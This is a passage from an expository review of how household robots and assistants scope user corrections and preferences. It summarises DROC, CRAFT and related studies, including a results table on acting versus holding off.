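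Part of the problem was that 93.0% of the agents' 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. But the two models still acted unsafely 10% to 60% of the time when given the original conversation instead of a note, so they also applied accurate records too widely. Judging a note by its wording did not reliably predict whether it would lead to unsafe actions. This weakens one advantage of DROC's written notes, because a user who finds a note reasonable still can't be sure how the robot will apply it.

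An agent that remembered nothing would have done very well in this test, just as a correction that was always active would have triggered in all ten steam-handle trials. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests whether household agents can recall the preferences they need to rearrange objects, not whether they can leave a preference aside. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests text-based assistants across contexts and finds that storing preferences in files helped them choose the right one but did not stop them from using preferences in the wrong context.

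CRAFT comes closest to testing both sides with robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues simulated 150 sites, each with an unstated rule about which objects to move or where to put them. For each of 36 scored jobs at a site, the program either chose an action or held off. The table gives averages for scenes it had not seen. The first two methods rely on remembered verdicts from similar scenes. The third, the scope ladder, uses a remembered verdict when a scene is almost identical to an earlier one. Otherwise, it combines memory with possible rules, giving more weight to whichever has predicted past verdicts better.

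| Method | Acceptable actions | Wrong actions | Held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious memory (NAPPING-mem) | 16.9 | 2.2 | 16.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour memory | 23.1 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Scope ladder | 24.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The cautious memory took the fewest wrong actions, but it held off in almost half of the jobs. A program that knew the true rule would have found an acceptable action in about 31 of the 36 jobs, so the cautious memory held off unnecessarily in at least a third of them. The scope ladder did slightly better than nearest-neighbour memory on both measures.

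These trials used simulated scenes and error-free yes/no verdicts. The program that generated the rules drew on the same families of rules as the learner, although the researchers removed the relevant family from the learner each time. The trials didn't compare the same robot before and after one correction, so the results show how the robot balanced acting and holding off over many verdicts, not how widely it applied a single correction.

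The robot could also ask what the user meant. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three questions per site, the scope ladder asked an average of 1.65, and its wrong actions fell from 4.5 to 4.0. Each answer covered every available action in the scene, which is a lot to ask of a user who has only said "Not there." A question like "Just this knife, or all knives?" would be easier to answer and would address the scope directly. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing questions according to what they would reveal about scope, but in early tests this worked no better than asking whenever the program was unsure.
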